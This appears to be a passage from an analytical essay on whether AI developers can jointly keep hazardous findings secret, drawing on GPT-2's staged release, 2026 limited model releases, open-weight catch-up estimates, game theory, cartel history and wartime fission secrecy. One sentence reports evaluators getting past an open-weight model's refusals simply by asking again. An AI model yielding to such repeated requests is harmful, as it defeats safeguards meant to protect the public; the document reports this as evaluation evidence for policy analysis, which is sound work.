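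The paper made replication fairly easy. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had announced in June that he would release a copy with 1.5 billion parameters. After discussions with OpenAI and others he decided not to, because he thought the field needed norms of caution before somebody built something truly dangerous. His copy was also much weaker than the original. The company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington adopted staged releases like OpenAI's.

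On 20 August, OpenAI wrote that coordination among developers was difficult but possible, and that nobody had yet publicly released a model of GPT-2's full size. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, released one they had trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same and that large models were the best tool for detecting machine-written text.

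OpenAI kept to its schedule and released the full GPT-2 in November, partly to complete a test of staged release. It said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its accompanying report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found that readers thought the full model's text only slightly more convincing than the next largest version's. OpenAI concluded that releasing in stages had been worthwhile because it gave researchers time to study the risks.

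More than five replications in six months is a rate of over ten a year. If one replicator in six publishes, the model predicts an average wait of about seven months for a public copy. The actual wait was just over six. One case cannot confirm the model, and this was not independent discovery, because the replicators were following a published paper. Leahy's restraint and the staged releases elsewhere no longer delayed public access once two graduates published their copy.

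The GPT-2 case is weak evidence about whether delay prevents harm, because the full release caused little visible harm. The delay gave researchers time to work on detecting machine-written text, though they could have done some of that work with the smaller versions.

### Withholding a model and withholding a finding

In 2026, Anthropic released a powerful model, Claude Mythos Preview, only to selected users. Through its Project Glasswing, Anthropic used the model to find flaws in other people's software so that defenders could fix them first. OpenAI made a limited release of another powerful model, GPT-5.6, later that year.

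These decisions differed from the one about GPT-2 because the models would stay on the companies' own computers rather than be offered for download. Each company was deciding whom to admit as a customer, and it could reverse that decision later. Copying a frontier model also costs far more than $50,000, but a rival may develop similar abilities without copying it. In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw some of its largest ever jumps in hacking ability from two models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos Preview could not limit access to GPT-5.5.

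Withholding a model is different from withholding what it has found. Building an equivalent of Mythos Preview takes data, chips and engineers, but learning of a particular flaw it found takes only a description, or another tool good enough to find the flaw again. A limited release leaves the flaw in place and reduces the number of people with the best tool for finding it, which lowers N and λ in the mathematical model without bringing either to zero.

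A limited release can also leave a developer with thousands of findings to protect. According to Joos, Project Glasswing produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. By Anthropic's count in November, about 4,500 of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers had no patch that it knew of. If outsiders found 5.7% of those in a year, they would find about 250. At the 12.7% rate from Herr and colleagues, they would find about 570, and at Samba's rate of one third, about 1,500. The real rate for these flaws could be very different, but a firm with thousands of secret findings should expect outsiders to discover some of them, even if each one seems unlikely to be discovered.

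### When open-weight models catch up

A limited release restricts a capability only until a comparable model is available elsewhere. Open-weight models weaken that restriction most, because users can remove their safeguards and run them where no developer can monitor their use.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in mid-2026 that open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months in hacking ability, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The 4-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on these tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The 7-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, including one with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far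 in these attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

AISI regards the network tests as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open-weight model, occasionally refused a task, but they got past these refusals by asking again. On tasks that both models could solve reliably, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. The lower price would let many more people search for flaws.

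Other estimates are similar. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had put the general gap at four to eight months, using outside data. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. Distillation may be one reason the gap is short, and the American firms' cooperation against it could lengthen the gap somewhat.

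If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its hacking ability between August and November 2026. But AISI warned that its estimate does not predict how soon open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. An unusually large advance may take longer to copy. The estimate covers only hacking, and the lag in biology could be longer or shorter.

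An individual finding also stays unknown for less time once a comparable open-weight model is released. Suppose that a new frontier model makes some flaw easy to find, and that only the five rivals have a comparable model for the first five and a half months. With λ at 0.2, the flaw has a 63% chance of staying unknown for that period. If 100 outsiders then start searching with an open-weight model, each at the same rate as a rival firm, the chance that the flaw remains unknown halves every 12 days. The figure of 100 is invented and may well be too low for popular software. A developer can therefore roughly estimate how long a finding will stay unknown from how it was found. If the developer found it through an ordinary request to its latest model, the finding is unlikely to stay secret long after open-weight models catch up.

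### Why Anthropic published its attack on HAWK

Anthropic chose to publish an attack on HAWK that it could have withheld. HAWK, a signature scheme, was a candidate US standard and had survived two years of expert review. Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found the attack, which effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Anthropic says the work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. It published the attack on 28 July 2026. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

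Publishing the attack was safe because nobody had deployed HAWK. Withholding it could have let HAWK become a standard and spread into products that companies would later have had to replace. The attack was also unlikely to stay unknown for long. Many organisations can afford the $100,000 needed to repeat the work, so the main obstacle was access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview.

The decision would have been much harder if HAWK had already protected banks and software updates, because replacing a signature scheme across many products takes years, far longer than the open-weight lag. Google faced that harder decision with its quantum attack, which an outsider matched after two months.

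### What delay can buy

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends mostly on how much defenders can do in that time. The next table gives the chance that nobody else has made the finding by the time a defence is ready, at three constant rates of rediscovery. The first is Ablon and Bogart's 5.7% a year, the second is the rate from the example with five rivals, and the third triples that rate as a guess at the effect of better AI tools.

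| Time needed for the defence | Ablon and Bogart's rate | Five rivals, λ = 0.2 | Five rivals, λ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | over 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Three months | 99% | 78% | 47% |
| One year | 94% | 37% | 5% |
| Five years | 75% | under 1% | almost none |

A firm that needs two weeks to add a filter to its online service will usually have that long, even at the highest rate. If it needs three months for a software patch, it will probably have them at the middle rate but has only about an even chance at the highest. A firm can reasonably rely on a delay of a year or more only if its finding is hard to repeat, and it cannot know for certain whether it is.

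Defending against the prompting method in the six-firm case requires several measures. Filters on the firms' own services take weeks. For open-weight models already in circulation, the useful defences lie outside AI, such as better screening of DNA orders. Microsoft and its partners took ten months to upgrade that screening. At the middle rate, a secret has about a 43% chance of lasting ten months.

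The delay still helps if people use it to prepare, but the other five firms and the companies that screen DNA orders cannot start preparing until somebody warns them.

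## When silence pays and when breaking it pays

Even when all the firms want what is best for the world, one of them can break the silence because of an honest error. A firm can also break it for commercial gain, despite every firm agreeing that silence is best.

### What a firm gains and loses

A firm that publishes a hazardous finding gets credit for it. This helps it recruit, because many researchers want to work where they can publish, and it may attract customers who conclude that the firm tests its models thoroughly. The firm also gains a reputation for candour, which is useful when regulators or journalists ask what it is hiding. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, note a similar effect in computer security, where a company that reports a break-in to a central agency shows customers that it takes security seriously.

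Publishing a hazardous finding can also harm the firm that publishes it. If the finding works on the firm's own models, its service becomes less safe. If someone uses the finding to hurt people, the firm can expect blame and perhaps lawsuits. Rivals may stop warning the firm about what they find, as some software developers do to punish leaks.

A firm that secretly uses a finding, such as a hazardous training method, gets no credit for it but may make more money. It risks exposure by an employee or a rival, and the resulting model may prove as dangerous as feared.

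A firm benefits less from silence, and more slowly. It avoids helping attackers, and if it shares what it knows in confidence, rivals have a reason to keep warning it about attacks on its own models. But confidential channels can leak. Gal-Or and Ghose cite Next Generation Software Services, a security company that cut its ties with CERT/CC in 2003, claiming that the centre had passed the company's reports of flaws to potential competitors. They also describe a hacker who intercepted CERT/CC documents and posted details of a flaw in Sun Microsystems software to a public mailing list.

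### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

In a prisoner's dilemma, each firm does better by breaking silence whatever the others do, even though all would be better off if all stayed silent. In an assurance game, or stag hunt, a firm does best by staying silent as long as the others do, and breaks silence only if it expects another firm to.

The table gives invented payoffs to one of two firms that hold the same finding. The other firm faces the same choices.

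| Game and choice | Rival stays silent | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: stay silent | 10 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: defect | 25 | 4 |
| Assurance game: stay silent | 10 | 0 |
| Assurance game: defect | 7 | 4 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a firm that knows its rival will stay silent still does better by breaking silence, because it gets 25 instead of 10. In the assurance game, a firm that knows this does better by staying silent too. If it is unsure, it should stay silent if it thinks its rival is more than 4/7 (about 57%) likely to do so.

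That is harder to achieve with six firms. If any one of five rivals can break the silence, and each decides independently, a firm needs to believe that each rival is about 89% likely to stay silent. A rumour that one competitor is preparing a paper could be enough to make the others publish first. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) describes bank runs similarly: a depositor who expects others to withdraw does best to withdraw too, but an outcome in which nobody runs is also stable.

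Firms in an assurance game mainly need reasons to trust each other, such as regular contact and advance notice of publications. In a prisoner's dilemma they need something that changes the payoffs.

### Which findings tempt firms to defect

An attack that works on every firm's safeguards usually creates an assurance game. A firm that publishes it before the fixes are ready exposes its own service, and it has few ways to profit from the attack in secret. But if the attack works only on rivals' models, publishing it embarrasses them and does the finder little harm. That situation is much closer to a prisoner's dilemma, though the attack may be technically the same.

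Methods for eliciting a dangerous capability probably start as an assurance game too. The six firms' prompting method would make all of their models more dangerous, and none of the firms could easily sell it. But the finders get no public credit while they stay silent, so they have a growing reason to publish. Publishing could eventually become more attractive than silence, which would turn the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

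Staying silent about flaws in other people's software is often easier than either game suggests. Under an embargo, the finder gets credit on a known date, so publishing early adds little, and using the flaw to break into systems is a crime. Silence until the patch is released is usually the finder's best choice, whatever rivals do.

Hazardous training methods are the clearest case of a prisoner's dilemma. Firms already hide such methods as trade secrets, so the difficulty is getting them to leave a method unused. A firm can take the lead by using the method if the other five hold back, and it falls behind by holding back if the others are all using it.

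The same problem can arise when selling a product would reveal merely that something is possible. Suppose a new kind of AI system would be very profitable, but releasing it would show hostile states that a certain weapons programme is feasible. Each firm would like the others to keep their versions off the market while it sells its own.

### When repeated dealings sustain silence

The payoffs above are for a single decision, but AI firms deal with each other repeatedly, so a firm that defects once may lose something in later dealings.

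A firm receives C in each period while all firms stay silent, D in each period while it defects unnoticed, and N in each period after cooperation collapses. Rivals take k periods to detect the defection. The firm weights the next period by δ, so a payoff of 10 one period from now is worth 10δ today.

A firm that always stays silent receives

C + δC + δ²C + … = C/(1 − δ).

A firm that defects receives D for k periods and N from then on, which is worth

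[D(1 − δ^k) + Nδ^k]/(1 − δ).

Silence is at least as good if C ≥ D(1 − δ^k) + Nδ^k. Rearranged, the condition is

δ^k ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

In the prisoner's dilemma above, C is 10, D is 25 and N is 4, so the right-hand side is 15/21, or about 0.71. Silence holds only if δ is at least 0.71 when k = 1, 0.85 when k = 2, and 0.92 when k = 4. If a period is three months, k = 4 means rivals take a year to notice.

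The quantity δ^k is the weight a firm puts on payoffs at the time of detection. In this example, the firm must weight those payoffs at least 71% as heavily as payoffs today, however long detection takes.

Dasdan proves a version of the condition in which rivals detect a defection only with some probability. With the same payoffs, a 50% chance of detection raises the required δ from 0.71 to 0.83, and a 10% chance raises it to 0.96. Dasdan also proves that if ending cooperation is the harshest penalty rivals can impose on a defector, no arrangement based on public information can sustain permanent silence at a lower δ. Firms that don't meet the condition therefore need to reduce the gain from defecting, detect defections more reliably, or find a harsher penalty.

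Larger groups find it harder to cooperate when a defector can take business from everyone else. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) gives the standard condition for competitors to sustain an agreement to keep prices high. If n equal firms share the profit and a cheat can capture all of it for one period, then δ, the value a firm places on next period's profit relative to this period's, must be at least 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two firms and 0.83 for six. A secret training method could similarly let one AI developer take its rivals' business if customers all move to the best model.

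Even when the condition holds, silence is only one possible outcome. If each firm expects the rest to defect, defecting is its best choice. Repetition therefore turns a prisoner's dilemma into something like an assurance game, in which the firms still have to trust each other.

### Why secrets are harder to protect than prices

If a firm publishes a finding under its own name, its rivals notice at once. That keeps k small, which favours silence. But the rivals cannot make the finding secret again, so they can only withhold cooperation on future findings. Losing that cooperation won't deter a firm that expects to need few warnings, or one that values the attention its paper would bring more than years of cooperation.

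The rivals may also not know whom to blame for a disclosure. A leak is visible immediately, but its source may be anonymous, and an outsider's independent discovery can look just like a leak. Cartels have the same difficulty when prices fall, because the cause may be a cheating member or weak demand. In one family of models that Levenstein and Suslow describe, cartel members respond to an unexplained fall with a temporary price war, because otherwise cheating would go unpunished.

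A similar rule would work poorly for AI firms, because AI tools are making some findings easier to rediscover. Suppose each period carries a 10% chance that an outsider's discovery is mistaken for a betrayal and ends the cooperation. With k = 1 and the same payoffs, the required δ rises from 0.71 to 0.79. Cooperation would last only ten periods on average, even if no firm ever defected.

Private use is harder still to deter, because rivals may never see it. When a competitor releases a much better model, they can't easily tell whether it used the forbidden method, bought more computing power or had a different good idea. As the detection delay k grows, δ^k approaches zero, and the condition eventually fails for any firm that gains from defecting, however patient it is.

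A firm that expects to win a race soon has another reason to defect, because its rivals' cooperation would be worth nothing to it after the race ends. Ordinary financial discounting does little by itself to encourage defection. At an interest rate of 10% a year, a firm with the payoffs above would stay silent even if rivals took about three and a half years to catch a defector. The firm's choice changes if it also thinks the race may end soon.

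| Chance each year that the race ends | Weight on payoffs a year ahead | Longest detection time at which silence still pays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 | About 3.5 years |
| 30% | 0.64 | About 9 months |
| 50% | 0.45 | About 5 months |
| 80% | 0.18 | Under 3 months |

These figures probably understate the temptation to defect, because they leave out any effect of defecting on who wins the race. A firm that believes a hazardous training method would win it for them may see the gain as far larger than 25. A firm about to run out of money also has reason to ignore the future.

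In *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, Levenstein and Suslow (2011) found that changes in individual firms' discount rates significantly affected how long modern international cartels lasted, while market interest rates did not. This is some evidence that a firm's own circumstances matter more than general interest rates, so AI firms that want a lasting agreement should pay attention to which member is closest to victory or bankruptcy.

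### How long cartels last and why they fail

Cartels are useful evidence because their members gain by cheating and usually cannot ask a court to enforce the agreement. Levenstein and Suslow's 2006 survey found that cartels lasted about five years on average across a range of studies, though many broke up within a year and some lasted decades. Economists had long expected them to collapse quickly.

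A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted only from January to November 1990 because one major producer refused to help raise prices. The diamond cartel, by contrast, lasted a century before its first breakdown. Average cartel lifespans are uncertain because many samples consist of cartels that prosecutors caught, which may differ from those that went undetected.

The closest parallel to a voluntary agreement among AI firms may be the international cartels of the 1920s and 1930s. Their members generally believed that their contracts were legal but unenforceable, so they could meet openly and agree on penalties but could not rely on outside enforcement. The 71 cartels in one sample lasted 8.3 years on average, or 3.7 years if those that ended with the Second World War are excluded. The lower figure probably understates how long such agreements could survive, because it leaves out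 cartels that were still operating when the war began.

Cheating was a smaller problem than the theory suggests. In the survey's 19 industry case studies, which cover 50 cartel episodes, the entry of new competitors ended just over a third of the episodes, bargaining problems ended about a quarter, and cheating ended only three. Statistical studies of larger samples attribute between 24% and 59% of breakdowns to "cheating and disagreement", but that category combines secret cheating with open quarrels. In the case studies, cheating and bargaining problems together account for about 30%, which is within that range.

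For AI firms, the equivalent of a new competitor is an outsider who makes the same finding and never agreed to keep it secret. The equivalent of a bargaining problem might be a dispute over when to end an embargo or which firm has to delay a product. The history of cartels suggests that AI firms should plan for both as carefully as for betrayal.

Secret cheating may still be a bigger threat to AI firms than it was to cartels, because successful cartels worked hard to make cheating visible. Some sold everything through a single agency, which left members no chance to cut prices. Members of a European cardboard cartel sent figures on orders, production and sales to a Swiss company, which returned only the totals. In the citric acid cartel, a company that sold more than its quota had to buy from one that had sold less. It is hard to imagine a similar report that would show whether a laboratory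 had used a forbidden training method.

The 2011 study found that cartels were significantly less likely to break up if they had a plan for compensating members when demand changed, and more likely to break up if they retaliated against suspected cheats. The study concludes that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels," but it is unclear whether punishment causes breakups, since a cartel that is already failing has more cheating to punish.

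A credible threat of punishment may matter even if a stable cartel rarely has to carry it out. When the First World War stopped German bromine producers from exporting, they could no longer punish the American firm Dow for breaking their agreement. Dow promptly began selling in the regions it had reserved for them.

Joint withholding also lacks two advantages that cartels have. A successful cartel directly raises its members' profits, whereas the benefits of silence go mostly to the public. A cartel that collapses can also form again, as many did after learning from an earlier failure. Firms that lose a secret may cooperate better on the next one, but they can't recover the first. The average cartel life of five years therefore seems more likely to overstate than understate how long joint withholding would last.

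### Free-riding on rivals' warnings

A firm can also fail its rivals without breaking the public silence, by accepting their warnings and giving none.

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, model two firms that each choose how much to spend on security and how much of the resulting knowledge to share. Sharing lets the recipient get the same protection for less money. When each firm chooses for itself, the stable outcome is that neither shares anything, even though both would be better off if an outside body could compel them to share.

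Suppose each firm would spend $10 million on its own, and sharing makes half of each firm's spending as useful to the rival as the rival's own. The simplest version of the model gives the following results.

| What the firms do | First firm spends | Second firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| Both share | $6.7 million | $6.7 million |
| Only the second shares | $5 million | $10 million |
| Neither shares | $10 million | $10 million |

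Both firms get the same protection in every case. When the first firm stops sharing, the second has to do more of its own security work and then has more knowledge to pass on. The first firm saves $1.7 million by not sharing. The second would have no reason to keep sharing, and both would spend $10 million.

The model assumes that a firm gains nothing when its rival suffers an attack. In reality, some of the rival's customers may switch to the firm, which gives it a more obvious motive for withholding. Gordon and colleagues also noted that, on the little evidence available in 2003, members of the industry groups that the US government had promoted to encourage information sharing were sharing very little.

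Gal-Or and Ghose reached a more hopeful result by including customers. In their model, two competitors choose how much to invest in security and how much security information to share, and then set prices. Sharing risks leaks that put off the firm's own customers, but learning that the firms are cooperating on security can also make customers more confident and increase demand for both firms. Each firm shares some, but never all, of what it knows if this effect is positive, and nothing if it is negative.

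In this model, firms share more when their products are close substitutes, because sharing strengthens demand for the rival's product. The rival can then raise its price, which makes it easier for the sharing firm to raise its own. Firms also share more when they join a group one after another than when they all decide at once, because the first firm's commitment encourages the next. Even so, they share less than would be best for society.

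The two models suggest that AI firms will warn each other about some dangers and not others. A biological attack carried out with any firm's AI would probably turn customers and regulators against the whole industry, so each firm has a reason to help its rivals prevent one. A jailbreak that makes one chatbot say something offensive may send customers to a competitor. By this reasoning, the prompting method in the six-firm case is among the findings firms are most likely to share.

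Both models cover a single round of decisions, but the members of the Frontier Model Forum deal with each other repeatedly and could stop helping a member that never contributes. To do that, they would need to know what that member is holding back, because a member that submits nothing may be free-riding or may have found nothing.

Gordon and colleagues suggest charging each member for the losses that other members suffer, minus a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if everyone shared fully. Each member would then have the right incentive, and the scheme would break even on average if all members shared fully. The scheme would not work well for the most hazardous AI findings, because most of the losses from a biological attack would fall on people outside the group.

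### Promises that depend on what rivals do

AI firms have said publicly that their restraint on developing and releasing models depends on what their rivals do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, lets the company lower its requirements in an area where another developer has released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

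The clause drew criticism when it appeared (Fortune, 2025). In game-theoretic terms, it is a limited form of retaliation, since OpenAI would respond to a rival's laxity but promises not to match it fully. That promise may have changed, since the company was revising the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

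Anthropic has also moved towards conditional promises. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web reported that critics cited this decision in a November statement calling the company unsafe. In June, Anthropic wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) describes Anthropic's conditions: several well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Anthropic argued that if it paused alone, a competitor would take the lead.

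Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reported in July that more than 1,200 employees at the leading firms had signed a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories said no laboratory could slow down alone because of competitive pressure.

Anthropic's statement describes an assurance game, although Axios called the situation a classic prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, a firm would keep going even if it were certain that every rival had stopped. Anthropic says it expects it would stop in that case. The statement is weak evidence of what the company would do, because a firm that intended to race ahead would also want its rivals to think it would stop if they did.

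A firm will sometimes accept a loss without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models even though this put it at a competitive disadvantage. In the same post, OpenAI proposed shared rules that would require laboratories to show that their safeguards work before passing agreed levels of capability, since a laboratory that holds back alone can fall behind. *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) points out that the proposal leaves open who would check.

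These statements concern models and apply only partly to hazardous findings. They show that leading firms think they owe restraint mainly to rivals who also practice it, and firms probably think about secrets in much the same way. But a conditional promise needs a condition that others can check. Anyone with access can test a released model's safeguards, but a firm cannot test whether a rival has found the prompting method, and asking could give the secret away.

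Retaliation is also irreversible when a firm publishes a finding because it suspects a rival of leaking, whereas a developer that lowers its safeguards because a rival did so can raise them again later.

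## What happened when scientists agreed to hold results back

In spring 1939, physicists in New York offered to hold back their results if their rivals in Paris did the same, the kind of conditional promise that AI firms make now. The French refused, and the attempt collapsed within days. Scientists in physics, cryptography and biology have since tried several times to hold back dangerous work, and some of those attempts lasted much longer.

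### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

Physicists learned in January 1939 that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus, a process called fission. Some saw that a bomb might be possible if each fission released enough neutrons to split more nuclei. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, had worried about such a chain reaction for years. In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart used letters and interviews to reconstruct how Szilard tried to keep the subject quiet.

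On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French group, suggesting that perhaps nobody should publish on the subject. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, wrote to Joliot that he was also working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. No cable had come by March, when Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski published their finding that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia physicists had just discovered this independently.

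The number of neutrons each fission releases was crucial, and nobody had yet published it. Fermi had answered Szilard's first request for secrecy with "Nuts!", but in March he agreed to accept a majority decision and asked the *Physical Review* to hold Columbia's papers. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that if Columbia stayed silent, Joliot would have to stop publishing too, because Columbia could read the French results while the French could not read Columbia's. Szilard overlooked how much Joliot stood to gain by publishing first.

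At the end of March, Szilard and the physicist Victor Weisskopf cabled a full proposal to Paris. Laboratories would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately.

Two leading British physicists agreed to help, and the organisers expected *Nature* and the Royal Society to cooperate. Niels Bohr joined, although he doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion or that anyone could keep important results from military experts. A laboratory in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. The organisers also recruited the editor of the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all important American physics papers.

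Joliot's group had several reasons for refusing. They believed in open science and thought that nuclear power would come much sooner than a bomb. If others published first, the group might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They strongly doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees loosely attached to Columbia. They had probably also seen an American news report that wrongly implied the Washington laboratory had beaten them to their main result.

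*Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's wartime history by Smyth, offers a simpler explanation, attributing Joliot's refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* that was submitted before all the Americans had joined. On both accounts, Joliot thought the other side was already publishing. In an assurance game, that belief can be enough to end cooperation.

The French team published its estimate of the number of neutrons on 22 April. Physicists in Britain and Germany quickly alerted their governments, which began official research. By then the Columbia physicists had given up on secrecy and asked the *Physical Review* to print their papers. No government had taken part in the attempt.

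### The American committee of 1940

Once war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but the Americans continued. Szilard asked the US government's uranium committee to act. In April 1940 an admiral attending one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

Szilard was already persuading authors one at a time to withhold their results. He held back a paper of his own on nuclear reactors and talked a graduate student into holding back a thesis. He also asked Fermi not to publish a measurement of how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons, which would show whether graphite could be used in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper, but he complied after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, made the same request.

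In June two Berkeley physicists published a result closely related to a paper that Szilard had just persuaded a Princeton physicist to withhold. They had not realized that their work was relevant to fission, so they had not broken an agreement. An AI researcher could similarly publish a harmless-looking result that completes a rival's hazardous finding. Secrecy makes this more likely because nobody can warn the researcher without explaining why.

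Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin set up a more systematic review. He chaired a subcommittee of the National Research Council, part of the National Academy of Sciences, and asked journal editors to send him fission papers they were unsure about publishing. The subcommittee read each paper and told the editor whether to publish. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Smyth called the arrangement "purely voluntary" and congratulated scientists on their complete cooperation.

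Weart's statement that physicists ran the scheme with no government participation is true of its legal basis, but Smyth's list of members suggests much closer ties to the government. Lyman Briggs, one of the six members of Breit's group, chaired the government's uranium committee, and four others, including Breit, sat on it from the summer of 1940. Most American physicists then went to work on government contracts, so few papers remained to review. The scheme still formally existed in June 1945. In 1946, according to APS News (2024), the army said that it wanted to relax the wartime restrictions and make useful research generally available.

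The carbon measurement may have been the most valuable result the physicists withheld. German scientists later measured the same quantity, got it wrong and abandoned graphite for heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure "might conceivably" have changed the course of the war. The effect is hard to judge because the German project had other problems, including poor coordination and confusion about how much uranium a bomb needed.

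### What the missing papers revealed

Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging a Soviet one.

Flyorov was right about the Americans, but his letter probably mattered less than the story suggests. *Georgy Flerov*, a profile from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, says it is unclear whether Stalin ever saw it. A 1995 article in The New York Review of Books says the letter probably would not have been enough by itself, since Soviet intelligence had also obtained a British report that a bomb was feasible. In *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), from the same museum, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, says the report reached Moscow in October 1941. The Soviet leadership ignored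 it at first, partly because the head of intelligence suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after information about German work arrived.

The Americans had hardly hidden that they were holding results back. TIME reported the "voluntary censorship" and noted that the *Physical Review* now appeared monthly instead of twice a month because it had so little new research it could print.

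Flyorov could infer from the gap in publications that a project existed, but he learned nothing about how to build a bomb. Soviet physicists learned more from published papers. Holloway says two of them relied heavily on a paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, when they calculated how much uranium a bomb would need. Peierls had wondered whether to publish it.

The silence in 1940 was revealing because papers suddenly stopped appearing on one of the busiest subjects in physics. An AI developer whose safety reports suddenly shrink gives a similar clue. It could avoid this by deciding, before it has anything to hide, which kinds of detail it will never publish. If a firm had always left out its elicitation methods, leaving out the six-firm prompting method would reveal nothing.

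### Voluntary review in cryptography

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, had good reason to fear academic research on codes, because better codes would be harder for it to break. In 1977 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee, applied for a patent on an encryption device. The Patent Office responded with a secrecy order and a threat of two years in prison, but withdrew the order in June 1978 after protests.

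That dispute and others led to the Public Cryptography Study Group, whose nine members included academics and the NSA's general counsel. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) describes the scheme the group proposed after rejecting compulsory review. The NSA would invite authors to send it their papers when they submitted them to a journal, and would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Neither authors nor publishers had to take part or comply.

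Davida, the only member to dissent, argued that nobody could cleanly separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to real systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a step towards a compulsory one.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers in a field that produced fewer than 100 a year, so a good share of authors were cooperating. It objected to only two, and the parties settled both cases. This is a weak test of authors' willingness to withhold results, because they had to do little more than mail in the other 44 papers. The NSA worried that a rare "blockbuster" might still be published.

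In 1989 Xerox decided not to publish a paper by one of its scientists, Ralph Merkle, on fast encryption in software. A reviewer who objected to the restriction gave a copy to John Gilmore, a computer consultant in San Francisco. Gilmore posted the text online and offered copies for $10 each (Gilmore 1989, *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*). He argued that wide access to encryption would protect privacy and make computer viruses harder to write. He also believed that publication exempted the paper from export controls.

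The participants disagreed about why Xerox had held the paper back. Gilmore had heard that the NSA threatened to stop buying from Xerox. *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections* (Markoff, 1989) reports that Xerox said the agency had asked it not to publish, but that the final decision was a business one. The NSA said it had no record of reviewing the paper. Gilmore thought Merkle would want the paper released, but Merkle wrote to the sites that received it to say he disagreed with Gilmore's action.

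Gilmore faced no criminal charge, and Xerox did not sue. The paper had gone to more than 8,000 sites. The NSA, Xerox and Merkle had all been willing to leave it unpublished, but Xerox had circulated copies for months without conditions, so anyone with a copy could publish it. The voluntary scheme continued afterward. An NSA spokeswoman told Markoff that the agency approved about 93% of the papers it received.

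### The pause on recombinant DNA

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that some of the resulting microbes might be dangerous. Several of the signatories led the field, so the pause would also delay their own work.

The agreement was to pause experiments rather than hide results, which made it easier to keep. Nobody had a finished discovery to withhold, and a laboratory that cheated would gain little credit because publishing the work would expose it.

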